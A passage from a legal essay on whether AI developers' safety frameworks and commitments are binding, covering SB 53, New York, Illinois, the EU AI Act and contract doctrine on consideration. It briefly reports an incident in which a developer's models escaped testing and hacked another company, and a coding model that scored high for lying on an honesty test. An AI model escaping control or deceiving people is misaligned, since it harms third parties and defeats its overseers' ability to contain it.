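New York's additions are mostly administrative, but they may matter more than the penalties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider requiring more reporting or publication. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and gives contact details. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney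 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

The Illinois audit partly answers the complaint that nobody checks whether developers comply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the one sent from one chamber to the other), bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

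Unlike an auditor under the Accord, the Illinois auditor must check whether a developer complies with a statute, including the duty to follow its own framework. But a developer that promises very little in its framework can pass the audit without doing much.

Other states may pass similar laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state model is emerging from the three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

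### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties directly, whatever a developer has promised. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the duties apply regardless of revenue. Some developers that SB 53 doesn't cover therefore still have safety duties under EU law.

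The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to apply the framework it gives the AI Office and to submit a report on each covered model. The public may see much less than the AI Office does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the company's full framework for California's purposes, but in the EU it is the public summary of a separate framework.

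Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't create a contract with the European Commission. The AI Act contains no fine for breaking the Code itself, so the Commission has to find a breach of the Act before it can fine a signatory. But a signatory that stops following the Code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

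A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A non-signatory has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, so the Code can in practice become the standard even for companies that rejected it. The Commission also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

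Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

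The AI Act also lets the Commission bind a developer more directly. If a developer offers to take certain measures during talks the Commission has opened about a serious systemic risk, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding. For example, if a developer offered 30 days of outside testing and the Commission made the offer binding, those 30 days would be compulsory in the EU even if no general rule required them.

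Private enforcement is almost as limited as it is in the American states. A company that builds its own AI product on the developer's model can complain to the AI Office, but the hospital, which only uses the model, has no such special right.

### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over several releases. The accusations show how differently people can read a framework once it has legal force.

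The February dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main internal safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

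OpenAI may well have meant that all along, but it published the clarification with the disputed release, when a company has most reason to prefer the lenient reading. In a contract case, a judge who can't resolve an ambiguity may read the term against the party that wrote it. An attorney general seeking a penalty can't count on this rule, because courts generally want a defendant to have had fair notice of what the law forbade. An ambiguous sentence could therefore protect a developer better under SB 53 than in its contract with the hospital.

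The September allegation is more serious because it concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for this law and published in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and the Midas Project objects that this framework does not assess loss of control.

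OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives OpenAI some discretion, because it says that OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and defines no tiers for it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation either, so the missing tier is a weak basis for a Californian case. On cyber offence, OpenAI could argue that it did the equivalent assessment under its Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" under that framework, which means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, and this is close to the description of tier three.

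OpenAI's defence is weakest on loss of control. Its framework defines three tiers for that risk and describes most of them as exploratory, but it also states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of such harm. If OpenAI made no such estimate for Astra, it would struggle to show that it followed its framework. The statement's present tense won't help OpenAI much. In *Kleinwort Benson*, the parent company avoided liability because it had only described its current policy, but SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the protocols it describes.

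OpenAI may have made the estimates and kept them private. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but it would raise a problem under SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments made under its framework, and their results, by the time it deploys the model. In the framework, OpenAI promises only to document the results in a model report and to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting". The Midas Project might do better to rely on the statute's publication duty than on the framework's wording.

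The evidence so far consists of published documents and OpenAI's short replies, which justify questions about loss of control but don't prove a violation. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty.

### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

When a developer writes its own framework and is liable for breaking it, its lawyers have a reason to remove precise commitments. The invented developer could replace "outside testers will have 30 days with each model before release" with "we may seek outside input where appropriate". Both sentences describe an approach to third-party assessment, but the developer could be fined only for breaking the first. OpenAI's framework has a sentence much like the second: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

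A precise commitment can expose a company to more legal risk than a vague one. According to the newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a framework in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, a release like that would give the Attorney General a strong case unless the framework contained the exception, whereas a company that had promised only to "consider honesty" before release would not face that risk.

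OpenAI's use of two documents suggests another way to limit legal exposure. The company says its *Frontier Governance Framework* meets "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. One innocent reason for the split is that the legal document has to use statutory definitions, which may not suit engineers. But the split also lets a developer keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law most clearly makes binding. One company's drafting can't show that SB 53 caused the vagueness, and voluntary frameworks were full of words like "appropriate" long before the law.

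Defenders of the approach argue that good rules are hard to write now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to check their claims. The aim is partly to collect evidence for better laws later.

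That argument explains why a legislature might leave the content to developers. It is a weaker defense of vagueness, because an official can't check a claim with no definite meaning and learns little from reading it. Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. They also think the state needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

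SB 53 sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document" as well as for breaking one, so a framework that omitted thresholds or cybersecurity altogether would itself be a violation. The state could also argue that a few empty phrases don't "describe" an approach, but a court would find little in the text to help it decide how much description is enough. New York's Attorney General has a better argument because the law there requires developers to describe matters "in detail", and the state's new office can make rules to implement it. Illinois requires an audit but kept California's weaker wording. The EU deals with vagueness most directly, because a developer there has to satisfy the Act whatever its framework promises.

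The objection is therefore largely right about California, where a developer usually takes on more legal risk by writing a precise promise than a vague one. Customers and investors may give developers a reason to be precise if they want details before they commit money. Developers also sometimes ask for stronger rules that would bind their competitors. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, wanted California to toughen it after the company's models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A legislature that wanted precise frameworks could require measurable thresholds, but it would give up some of the flexibility that made the law acceptable.

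### What federal law could change

The federal government could remove the state duties before New York and Illinois have applied theirs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order by President Trump directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The administration's policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

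An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Californian developers still have to follow their frameworks unless Congress passes a law that overrides SB 53, or a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. By its own terms, SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. The Illinois bill lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard, provided that the standard includes comparable audits. California and New York let a developer substitute federal rules only for the duty to report incidents.

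The main bills in Congress would mostly add to what the law already requires. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer's own framework would remain important. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders.

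Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the hypothetical developer's position most directly, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator approved a model on condition that outside testers had 30 days with it, the developer would have a legal duty to the government to give them that time, whether or not it had ever promised to.

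## What counts as more than the law requires

Under the pre-existing duty rule, doing or promising to do what the law already requires is not consideration. If a regulator had already ordered the hypothetical developer to give outside testers 30 days, the developer would have trouble charging the hospital for the same 30 days. A similar rule covers duties under an existing contract, which matters when the parties change that contract. For a safety commitment, the first place to look for an existing duty is usually a statute.

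Under section 73 of the Restatement, the main American version of the rule, performing a legal duty owed to the promisor is not consideration if the duty is "neither doubtful nor the subject of honest dispute". Both sides of a bargain usually promise something, but "promisor" here means the side that offered something in return for performance of the duty, such as a hospital that offers a bonus.

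The section's rule doesn't apply if the duty is doubtful or the parties honestly disagree about it. A performance similar to the duty also counts as consideration if it differs from the duty in a way that reflects "more than a pretense of bargain". The difference can be small, but it must be real and not something the parties invented to get round the rule.

### A witness, two policemen, a colliery and a mother

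In *Collins v Godefroy* (1831), Godefroy was suing an attorney for negligence and wanted Collins as a witness. He had Collins served with a subpoena, a court order to attend, and promised him a guinea a day for his lost time, according to LawTeacher's *Collins v Godefroy* (2021). Collins attended for six days, but nobody called him to give evidence. He sued for his six guineas and lost because the subpoena already obliged him to attend. Collins was an attorney, and Casemine's *Collins v. Godefroy* records his argument that court officials often allowed professional witnesses something for lost time when calculating costs. The judges answered that this practice didn't change the law.

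A constable succeeded in claiming a reward in *England v Davidson* (1840). According to counsel's summary twenty years later in the Court of Common Pleas case *Shadwell v Shadwell & Anor*, the defendant had offered the reward for information leading to a felon's conviction, and the constable of the district where the crime took place supplied it. The court in *Davidson* held that his information was good consideration. Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, thought there might be "services which the constable is not bound to render", but he didn't identify what this constable had done beyond his duty.

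A New Jersey court reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Gray v. Martino* (1918). A woman whose jewellery had been stolen promised a special police officer in Atlantic City $500 if he could get her the names and addresses of the thieves. She recovered the jewellery but did not pay him. The appeal court presumed that the officer had acted in the course of his public duty and reversed the judgment he had won. The two courts differed mainly in what they were willing to assume. A developer that wants to be paid for extra safety work has a stronger claim if it can show where its legal duty ends.

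The House of Lords decided what counted as more than a legal duty in *Glasbrook Bros v Glamorgan County Council* (1924). During a coal dispute in July 1921, strikers in South Wales drove out the "safety men" who ran the pumps that kept the mines from flooding. The colliery manager told the local police superintendent that these men would return only if police lived at the pits. The superintendent thought a mobile force would be enough, but he agreed to station seventy constables there, and the manager signed a form guaranteeing payment, according to Casemine's *Glamorgan CC v. Glasbrook Bros Ltd*. The safety men went back to work and the mines survived. When the council sent a bill for £2,200 11s 10d, the company refused to pay, arguing that the police had only done their duty.

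The company lost by three votes to two. Australian Contract Law's *Glasbrook v Glamorgan County Council* reprints the Lord Chancellor's test. The police could not charge for the garrison if they had judged, "reasonably and in good faith", that it was necessary to protect life and property, but they could if they thought it "a superfluity" and agreed to it only to satisfy the manager. Viscount Finlay, in the extracts in *Glasbrook Brothers Limited v Glamorgan County Council*, added the condition that the police must be able to provide the special protection "without interfering with the discharge of other duties elsewhere". The two dissenting judges accepted that the police can't charge for protection they already owe, but thought the garrison had become part of that duty once threats had driven the safety men out.

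English judges still use *Glasbrook*, mostly in disputes about football policing. In *Leeds United Football Club v West Yorkshire Police* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that the police had no right to charge the club for policing the streets and car parks around its stadium. The police argued that this work mainly benefited the club and its customers, but the judges held that who benefits is at most one factor. They gave more weight to whether the officers were on public or private land. Police Law Blog's *Police cannot charge for football match-day policing on public land* reports that the court reached the same result in 2017 for land next to Ipswich Town's stadium that the club largely controlled. By analogy, the fact that a hospital benefits most from a safety test doesn't show that the test exceeds the developer's legal duty.

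*Ward v Byham* (1956) shows how little beyond a legal duty can be enough to make a promise binding. After an unmarried couple separated, the father wrote that the mother could have their daughter and £1 a week if she proved that the girl would be "well looked after and happy" and let the girl decide for herself whether to live with her. He stopped paying when the mother married someone else. A statute already obliged her to maintain the child, so he argued that she had given him nothing in return. The Court of Appeal made him pay. Two of the three judges relied on the terms of the letter, which asked for more than bare maintenance. The third, Lord Justice Denning, assumed that the mother had only done her legal duty but would have enforced the promise anyway, because her care for the child benefited the father.

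These people are not much like a company that must obey a safety statute. The plaintiff in *Rheinhauer v. De Krieges*, a New York case about events in 1940, comes closer because she held no public office. She found some property, knew whose it was and returned it. Keeping it would have been larceny. The court held that she "did that and only that" which the law demanded of her, so returning the property could not support a promise of a reward.

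No court has yet applied the pre-existing duty rule to an AI developer's safety commitment. If one followed *Rheinhauer*, a developer could not collect a promised bonus just for publishing a report that SB 53 requires. But the developer could argue that its legal duty was uncertain, which the finder could not, because the law on larceny was clear, while many duties in SB 53 depend on what a developer wrote in its own framework and what those words mean.

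### Reasons for the rule, and objections to it

Mr Justice Byles, who dissented in *Shadwell*, gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that a person who does what he is already bound to do gives nothing of value in the eyes of the law. The second was that he can hardly claim the earlier duty wasn't his real motive. Byles accepted that a person may welcome encouragement to do his duty even when he is ready to do it without any.

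In the police cases, judges have worried more about extortion. If a constable could charge a victim for catching a thief, he would have a reason to do nothing until someone offered money. An old American textbook passage, *Sec. 51. Consideration May Consist In Promise Or Act*, states, "An officer cannot bargain in respect to his zeal". Under the same passage, a firefighter who risked his life in a rescue could collect a promised reward, because his duty did not require him to take that risk.

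Critics have attacked all of these reasons. Performing a legal duty often has value to the other side, because people break their duties and the law can be slow to make them comply. Denning took this view in *Ward* and repeated a year later, in *Williams v Williams*, that performing an existing duty should be sufficient consideration unless the deal is "contrary to the public interest". His approach has not replaced the general rule for legal duties, but it fits the hospital's position well. Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, so a developer's promise to obey that law would give the hospital a right to sue that it otherwise lacks.

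Byles's point about motive is also weak, at least in the United States. Under section 81 of the Restatement, consideration doesn't have to be the reason a party made its promise. People commonly act from several motives, and courts enforce their contracts without ranking those motives.

The worry about extortion is better founded, but judges could deal with it directly by refusing to enforce deals that are against public policy or that one side made under improper pressure. The pre-existing duty rule also makes harmless deals unenforceable, and people who want to exploit others can avoid it by adding something small to what they already owe. Professor Sutton argues, in a book that Ellinghaus reviews in *Consideration Reconsidered Considered*, that in some difficult cases the question of consideration becomes a choice between social policies. That would explain why a constable won his case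 in England while another lost in New Jersey.

The extortion argument has some force even against a private developer, though it isn't a public officer and taxpayers don't pay it to be careful. A developer that offered to follow safety law more carefully for customers who paid extra would be using the threat of breaking the law to raise its prices. The rule makes such a charge hard to collect.

### Which promise fails

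The rule determines whether the developer's act, or its promise to act, can count as consideration for the other side's promise. It doesn't release the developer from its own promise, even if that promise is only to obey the law. Whether the developer's promise is binding depends on what the other side gave for it.

Godefroy's promise in *Collins* was unenforceable because Collins had given nothing for it. Suppose Godefroy had instead paid Collins a guinea in advance, and Collins had promised to attend but stayed at home. The rule would not have protected Collins, because Godefroy would have given something for Collins's promise.

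| What the developer gives or promises | Can the developer enforce the return promise? | Can the other side enforce the developer's promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the law requires | Generally no | Yes, if the other side has paid for it |
| Something extra | Yes, if the other side bargained for it | Yes, if the other side has paid or promised to pay |

The table assumes that the words are definite enough and that the parties meant them to bind. The first row covers only a customer who has already paid, because the position of a customer who has only promised to pay is less certain. If the rule releases the customer from its promise, a court may decide that the developer is free as well. The Restatement rejects any general requirement that both parties be bound for either to be bound, but some judges still reason that way.

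The rule rarely affects an ordinary purchase. The hospital pays $2 million a year to use the developer's models. No law obliges the developer to supply them, so that alone is consideration for the hospital's promise to pay. If the same contract contains a term such as "the supplier will comply with all AI safety laws", the hospital can sue for breach of that term even though it only repeats existing duties. The rule matters most when someone offers a separate payment, discount or release purely in return for safety work.

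### The hospital and 0, 1 or 30 extra days

To isolate the rule, suppose the main contract doesn't mention testing, and the hospital then signs a separate agreement promising a further $100,000 for safety work on the developer's next model. The law still requires only a published framework and a summary of tests.

If the developer promises only to publish the framework and the summary, with no extra days, then under the general rule the hospital can refuse to pay, as Godefroy did, even after the developer has published both. But if the hospital paid the $100,000 in advance and the developer published nothing, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, and the state could seek its own penalty under the statute.

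If the developer also lets outside testers use the model for a day before release, it can probably collect the full sum, because courts don't ask whether an exchange was fair. The hospital can't hold back the part it thinks paid for compulsory paperwork, because one item of consideration can support the hospital's entire promise to pay.

The hospital's best defence would be that the day was a pretense. Suppose the testers need a week just to connect their software, and emails show that both sides knew this and added the day because a lawyer told them to add something. Section 73 targets such arrangements. An English court would find it harder to dismiss a day that the developer actually provided, though it too could ask whether anybody had bargained for it.

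The 30 extra days clearly count because no statute required the developer to give them to testers. The developer can therefore enforce the hospital's promise to pay, and the hospital can enforce the 30 days.

Going from one day to 30 therefore greatly changes what the hospital gets but has very little effect on whether the developer gave consideration. A developer would also exceed its duty if it gave the hospital the test summary two weeks before publication, or showed it full results where the law requires only a summary.

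### When the statute is unclear

The example is easy because everyone knows what the law requires, which often won't be true under SB 53. Suppose the developer's Californian framework promises outside testers "adequate time". The developer honestly believes a week is adequate. The hospital's lawyers think testing a model of this size takes about 30 days, and that the statute therefore already obliges the developer to allow that long. The two sides settle the dispute by agreeing that the developer will allow 30 days and the hospital will pay $50,000 towards the cost.

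If a judge later rules in another case that "adequate" meant 30 days all along, the hospital should still have to pay, because the duty was doubtful when the parties signed and they disagreed about it honestly. American courts have long enforced compromises of this kind. Page's *Sec 613 Dispute As To Fact Or Law* treats an honest dispute about legal rights as a sufficient basis for a compromise, even when the parties know all the facts. In the Oregon case *Smith v. Farra* (1891), the court said it is no defence "that the parties were mistaken as to the law", because otherwise every settlement would depend on whether a court later agreed with it, and settling would be pointless.

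Those authorities concern people settling claims against each other, and the hospital has no claim of its own under SB 53. But Section 73 doesn't require a claim. It is enough that the duty itself was doubtful.

The doubt has to be real. If the developer's own lawyers had advised it that the framework required 30 days, the developer could not create a dispute by telling the hospital otherwise. The duty might still be doubtful on an objective reading, but a judge who had seen the advice would be reluctant to help the developer collect.

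Under this limit, a company can benefit from unclear drafting, because a vague framework can make it easier to charge customers for work that the law may already require. If a customer had promised OpenAI extra money for the disputed safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the wording that OpenAI itself called "ambiguous" would have helped the company collect payment.

### When the law catches up

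Safety commitments often cover things that the law later requires. Suppose that in 2026 the hospital promises the developer $100,000 in return for 30 days with each new model over three years, and that a new statute requires the same 30 days from 2028. The developer's promise went beyond the law when the developer made it.

The better view is that the contract stays binding, because courts look for consideration at the time of the exchange. Section 1605 of California's Civil Code gives this view unusually clear support by excluding from good consideration any burden that a person is "at the time of consent lawfully bound to suffer". That exclusion does not cover outside testing that a developer had no duty to allow when it agreed to it in 2026, even if a later law requires it. No court has yet decided this question for an AI safety commitment, though, and there is little general case law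 on duties that arise after a promise.

The hospital has little chance of getting out of paying for something the law now requires of the developer anyway, unless the contract ends the payment when the law changes. Courts sometimes release a party when an unexpected event destroys the main purpose of its contract, but rarely because the bargain has become a poor one. The developer also can't treat the statute as replacing its promise unless the contract says so.

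The date of the exchange can depend on how the hospital words its offer. If the hospital says "We promise to pay if you promise to give testers 30 days with your next model," a contract forms as soon as the developer agrees. If it says "We will pay if you give testers 30 days with your next model," it is offering to pay for an act, and no contract forms until the developer at least begins. If the new statute takes effect after that second offer but before the developer begins, the developer will be doing only what the law requires when it lets the testers in, and the hospital can invoke the rule.

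Renewals also reset the date. If the 2026 contract expires and the parties sign a new one in 2029, the developer has to provide some consideration other than the 30 days. Continuing to supply the models will usually be enough.

It is harder to tell whether a promise goes beyond the law when the law has passed but is not yet in force. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028. If a developer covered by that law promises a customer in December 2026 that it will have an audit every year from 2027, the 2027 audit clearly goes beyond the law. If it promises audits only from 2028, the developer could argue that it had no duty to be audited on the day it signed. Section 1605 would support that argument if Californian law governs the contract. The customer would answer that the statute had already fixed the duty and the date, so the developer had offered nothing new. Either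 argument could win, but the customer's seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

A large developer can also add to what the law requires of it by writing 30 days of testing for catastrophic risks into the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. If it publishes the framework in January and offers the hospital the same 30 days of testing for $100,000 in March, it is trying to sell something the law already requires it to do. The sale would be valid if the developer made it before publishing the framework. Developers therefore have a modest commercial reason to keep some of their safety work out of their frameworks.

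A later statute may prohibit what the developer promised, for example by barring foreign testers from seeing unreleased models. The developer is then usually excused from the part of the promise that has become illegal. This excuse is separate from the question of consideration, and the rest of the contract may remain binding.

### When the developer owes the duty to someone else

Suppose no statute requires the 30 days of testing, but the developer has already promised them to its cloud provider. It then offers the hospital the same 30 days for $100,000. The hospital might object that the developer already had to allow the testing.

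The majority in *Shadwell v Shadwell* (1860) rejected an objection of that kind. Lancelot Shadwell was engaged to Ellen Nicholl, and because an engagement was then a legally binding contract, he already owed her the marriage. His uncle wrote to say how glad he was about the engagement and promised him £150 a year until his income as a barrister reached 600 guineas. The nephew married, and the uncle paid for twelve years and part of a thirteenth. After the uncle died, the nephew sued the estate for the arrears.

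Two of the three judges at the Court of Common Pleas still found consideration. Chief Justice Erle reasoned that the nephew might have taken on expenses that would ruin him if the income stopped, and that a near relative has an interest in seeing a young man settled. The third judge, Byles, thought that the uncle had written "no more than a letter of kindness" and had never asked his nephew to marry. He also argued that the pre-existing duty rule should apply no matter who the duty is owed to. The nephew died soon after the judgment and his family settled the case, so no higher court reviewed it.

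*Shadwell* is a shaky precedent because Byles was probably right about the letter. *The Eurymedon* (1974) gives the same principle a firmer basis in a commercial setting. Stevedores in Wellington negligently damaged a drilling machine while unloading it from a ship. The shipping document set a one-year time limit for claims against the carrier and any contractors it used. The machine's owner sued the stevedores after the year had passed. To rely on the time limit, the stevedores needed a contract with the owner, but the only thing they had done for the owner was unload the goods, which they were already obliged to do for the carrier.

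The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, decided for the stevedores by three to two. Lord Wilberforce held that a promise to do what one already owes to a third party can be good consideration, because the person who receives the promise gets "the benefit of a direct obligation which he can enforce". The hypothetical hospital would get the same benefit, because its agreement with the developer would let it enforce the 30 days itself instead of relying on the cloud provider to do so.

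American law has moved in the same direction. Section 73 covers only duties owed to the promisor, and its official comment notes a tendency to accept performance of a contractual duty owed to someone else as consideration. So a developer that has promised 30 days to its cloud provider can generally sell the hospital a promise of the same 30 days.

The position is different when the developer owes the 30 days to the state under SB 53. That duty is not a contractual duty to the hospital, and the hospital can't enforce it, so Lord Wilberforce's reasoning would seem to apply here too. But the old treatise section *Sec 585 Performance Of Duty Imposed By Law* covers duties imposed by law and owed to the other party, a third person or the general public. The comment to section 73 also treats a public duty as potentially owed to the promisor as a member of the public. On that view, the developer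 can't charge the hospital for performing the duty.

This is hard to justify for a private company. The hospital gains the same right to sue whether the developer's earlier duty came from a cloud contract or from a statute, yet the developer can charge for that right only in the first case. A well-advised developer would ask a court to extend *The Eurymedon* to statutory duties that customers can't enforce. The hospital would reply that nobody should have to pay a company to obey a safety law, and under current authorities, particularly *Collins* and *Rheinhauer*, the hospital has the stronger argument.

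## Promises made to a regulator

Unlike the hospital, a regulator rarely pays a developer for anything. The invented developer's letter to its regulator promises the same 30 days, but the letter is probably not a contract under American or English law unless the regulator gave something in return. A lawyer would check first whether the official had authority to make a deal, then what the government gave, and then which document records it.

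### Authority to make a deal

American courts find a contract with the federal government only if there was an intention to contract, an offer and acceptance, consideration, and an official with actual authority to bind the government. An employee who merely seems to have authority can often bind a private company, but not the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), local agents of a government insurer told Idaho farmers that it would cover spring wheat sown where their winter wheat had failed, although a regulation excluded such crops. After a drought destroyed the wheat, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the insurer owed nothing, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority.

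That rule protects the government, and a developer would find it harder to use. An agency can usually fix the problem by having someone with authority approve the deal. But if the agency never had the power to do what it promised in return, the developer could argue that it received nothing for its own promise.

The relevant statute often determines whether an official has the authority to make a binding agreement. California's Attorney General, for example, can sue under SB 53 and can settle such a suit. A White House adviser probably can't bind an agency by telling a company over the phone that the agency will leave it alone.

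### Forbearance, and what a government can't sell

A regulator may have no money to offer, but its agreement not to use its powers can be consideration. Under section 74 of the Restatement, giving up a claim that turns out to be invalid can still be consideration if the facts or the law were uncertain, or if the party giving it up believed that a court might fairly uphold it.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a developer left a failed test out of its published summary, and the developer denies that the law required it to include the test. They agree that the regulator will not seek a penalty over that summary, and that the developer will give outside testers 30 days with each of its next three models. If a court later holds in another case that developers may leave out such tests, this developer must still give testers the 30 days, because the law was uncertain when they made the deal.

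A regulator can't make a developer's promise binding by threatening to bring a claim it knows is hopeless, because dropping such a claim isn't consideration. If the official made the threat in bad faith, the developer may also be able to cancel the deal for duress. Promising a decision that the agency already has to make isn't consideration either. If a company has met every legal condition for a permit, for example, the agency can't demand 30 days of testing in exchange for issuing it.

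Governments also can't easily bargain away their power to make new rules. The leading American case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), came out of the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators didn't have enough money to pay the depositors of every failed savings bank, so they encouraged healthy institutions to take over the failed ones. In return, the buyers could count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which the failed bank's liabilities exceeded its assets, toward the capital the law required them to hold. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this treatment. Three institutions that no longer met the capital rules sued, two of them after regulators had seized their banks.

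The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages. In the main opinion, Justice Souter read the contracts as promises to bear the cost if the law changed, not as promises to leave the law alone. The government could make such promises without giving up any power to legislate. If the banks had claimed that Congress could not apply the new law to them, they would have had to show that the government had surrendered that power in unmistakable terms. There are some powers that the government cannot surrender by contract.

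A regulator can therefore promise to drop one claim about one release, but it can't safely promise never to require outside testing, because Congress could pass a testing law the following year regardless of what the agency had signed. A developer that had given 30 days in exchange for that promise might have nothing to enforce, or at best a claim for money.

### Five kinds of document

The document that records a deal is evidence of whether the two sides meant to be bound, and it affects what the regulator can do about a breach. This table lists the usual instruments from weakest to strongest.

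| Instrument | Usual legal force | What the regulator can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | No contract | Criticise the company, or bring a deception case if it has that power |
| Memorandum of understanding | Depends on the text, and often none | Usually complain; sue if the text is really a contract |
| Contract | Binding, given authority and consideration | Sue for money or for an order to perform |
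| Settlement | A contract that also resolves a legal claim | Sue on the settlement, or revive the old claim if the terms allow it |
| Consent decree | A court order | Ask the court to punish the company for contempt |

A consent decree binds a company more firmly than an ordinary settlement does. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), an insurance agent and his former company settled a case mid-trial, and the judge dismissed it without mentioning the settlement in his order. When they later disagreed over the agent's files, the Supreme Court held that the federal trial court had no automatic power to enforce the settlement. It was an ordinary contract, and a claim for breach belonged in state court unless there was a separate basis for federal jurisdiction. If the judge had made the terms part of his order, the court could have enforced them itself. A company also generally needs the court's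 approval to change a consent decree.

A document's title doesn't determine where it belongs in the table. Officials often call a document a memorandum of understanding because they don't want a contract, but some memorandums contain everything a contract requires.

### The carmakers' agreements with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, on a framework for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions from new cars. They promised to go beyond federal law by cutting average emissions 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026, across the cars they sold nationwide. Credits for electric and other advanced vehicles could supply up to one percentage point of each year's cut.

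At the time, the promise was weaker than federal law, because Obama administration rules required cuts of roughly 5% a year. But the Trump administration had proposed to freeze the standards, and in spring 2020 it issued a final rule requiring cuts of only 1.5% a year. The carmakers, joined by Volvo, signed binding agreements in August 2020 to make cuts of 3.7% a year, more than double the federal requirement.

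The 2019 framework was only an outline. In 2020 each of the five carmakers signed its own contract with the board, so California could enforce each contract against the company that signed it. The carmakers also agreed not to challenge the state's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. California agreed to treat a company that met the agreed cuts as complying with the state's own rules.

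This exchange fits section 74 well. In September 2019 the federal government had revoked California's permission to set its own standards, and the state was suing to get it back, so nobody knew whether it could enforce its rules. The state gave up a doubtful right to insist on those rules, and the companies gave up doubtful objections to them. Each side therefore gave consideration, even though a court might later have decided that one of them had given up nothing of value.

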